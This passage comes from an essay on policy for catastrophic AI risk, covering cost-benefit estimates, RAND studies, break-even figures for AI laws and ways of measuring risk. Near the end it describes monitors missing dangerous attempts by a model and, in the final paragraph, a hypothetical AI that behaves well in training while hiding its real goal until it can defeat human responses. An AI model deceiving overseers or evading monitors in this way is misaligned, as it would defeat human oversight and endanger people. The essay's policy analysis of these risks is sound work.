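Leigh, by contrast, argues that uncertainty about disasters nobody has imagined is a reason to give more weight to prevention. He points out that no one worried about nuclear weapons or rogue superintelligence a century ago, and that humanity can't learn from an extinction and try again. His argument supports general preparations, such as monitoring and emergency planning, more than any particular rule, because an official can't know whether a rule would stop a disaster that nobody has described. Estimates can also be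 too high.

He also thinks that without cost-benefit analysis, governments would have no disciplined way to consider how much humanity could lose. That seems right about the size of the loss, but the size of the loss is the best understood part of the calculation.

### What the money would achieve

RAND's second study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), is a survey of experts and contains no break-even calculation. In early 2025, 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and over the rounds they became more skeptical that most were feasible. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards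 and government restrictions the least.

The specialists judged whether a measure was desirable and feasible as well as whether it would change developers' behavior. A strict rule could rank low because Congress would never pass it, even if it would work well. Their skepticism is therefore better evidence that a precaution is unlikely to be adopted than that it would do little good once adopted. Both matter to a government deciding where to direct its effort.

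An effective precaution may not stay effective for long. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models what happens after a leading developer demonstrates a dangerous capability. Hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so reproducing the capability gets cheaper and more groups have a reason to acquire it. A government trying to keep it from untrustworthy groups would then have more of them to stop every year. Jones's model applies one level of effectiveness to the whole period, so it could overstate the benefits of a long program of controls.

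A country can't make itself safe from advanced AI by acting alone. A company or country that pauses while its rivals carry on may fall behind them, and it bears the full cost of the delay for a small reduction in risk. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky advances, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026).

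On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, their package costs about $2.2 million for each American death avoided, well below the $10 million or more that US agencies will spend to prevent one. It would also save people in other countries. If it lowered the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 5 million lives on average, at about $80,000 each. Some charities in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. The package is therefore good value for a government that would otherwise spend the money on domestic safety rules, but a poor choice for a donor who values all lives equally and would otherwise give to those charities.

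Like Livermore, Leigh expects governments to spend too little on preventing catastrophes. One country's precautions protect everyone, so each government can wait for others to act. Companies profit from more capable systems, while much of the benefit of safety goes to other people. Politicians get little credit for preventing disasters. These are good reasons not to judge the size of the danger by current budgets, but they don't determine how much budgets should rise.

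### AI policy without an official estimate

Axios reports that the White House has so far built a voluntary framework for advanced AI that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Because the framework is voluntary, OIRA has no regulation to review, which is the gap Livermore described. Legislatures can also act without a cost-benefit analysis, so California, New York and Illinois did not need to estimate the catastrophes their AI laws would prevent.

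A rough break-even analysis would still be possible. Suppose a national law cost $10 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the decade's risk of catastrophe by one in 65,000. If a California law cost that state's economy the same amount, and California counted only the benefits to its residents, about an eighth of Americans, the law would have to lower the risk by about one in 8,000. A state that ignores the benefits to everyone else will therefore reject some laws that would be worthwhile for the country as a whole.

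Evidence can rarely distinguish between probabilities this small, but the calculation could still show that a position is weak. Someone who opposes the $10 billion law as too expensive would have to believe that its effect is smaller than one in 65,000, or that the cautious figures are not cautious enough.

Governments could instead set a limit on the risk they will accept, as they have done for nuclear systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that governments have not agreed on a limit for AI, and argues that democratic deliberation should determine the acceptable level of harm to human life. With a limit, officials would not have to put a price on lives, but they would still need to estimate the risk to know whether a company exceeded the limit.

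### Better inputs

A government could gather some of the missing evidence if it had early access to new models. It could run the same dangerous task with and without a safeguard and measure how often the safeguard fails. Analysts could then split a disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is, as nuclear engineers do. If a model attempted something dangerous in one of every 1,000 long tasks, and monitors missed one attempt in 50, one task in 50,000 would include an undetected attempt. Halving the monitors' failure rate would halve the rate of undetected attempts, and the government would know how much that reduction had cost.

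Such measurements go out of date quickly. In a RAND experiment published in 2024, teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or other ways to use the models to cause mass harm. The experiment also tested models far weaker than today's, so an analyst who used its result now would probably underestimate the danger.

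Records of real accidents would also help, particularly with the smaller disasters in Jackson and Frelinger's scenarios. Shulman and Thornley worry, among other things, about a system that behaves well in training and hides its real goal until AI systems are powerful enough to defeat any human response. Accident records would be much less useful for assessing this danger, because the system's record would look excellent until then.
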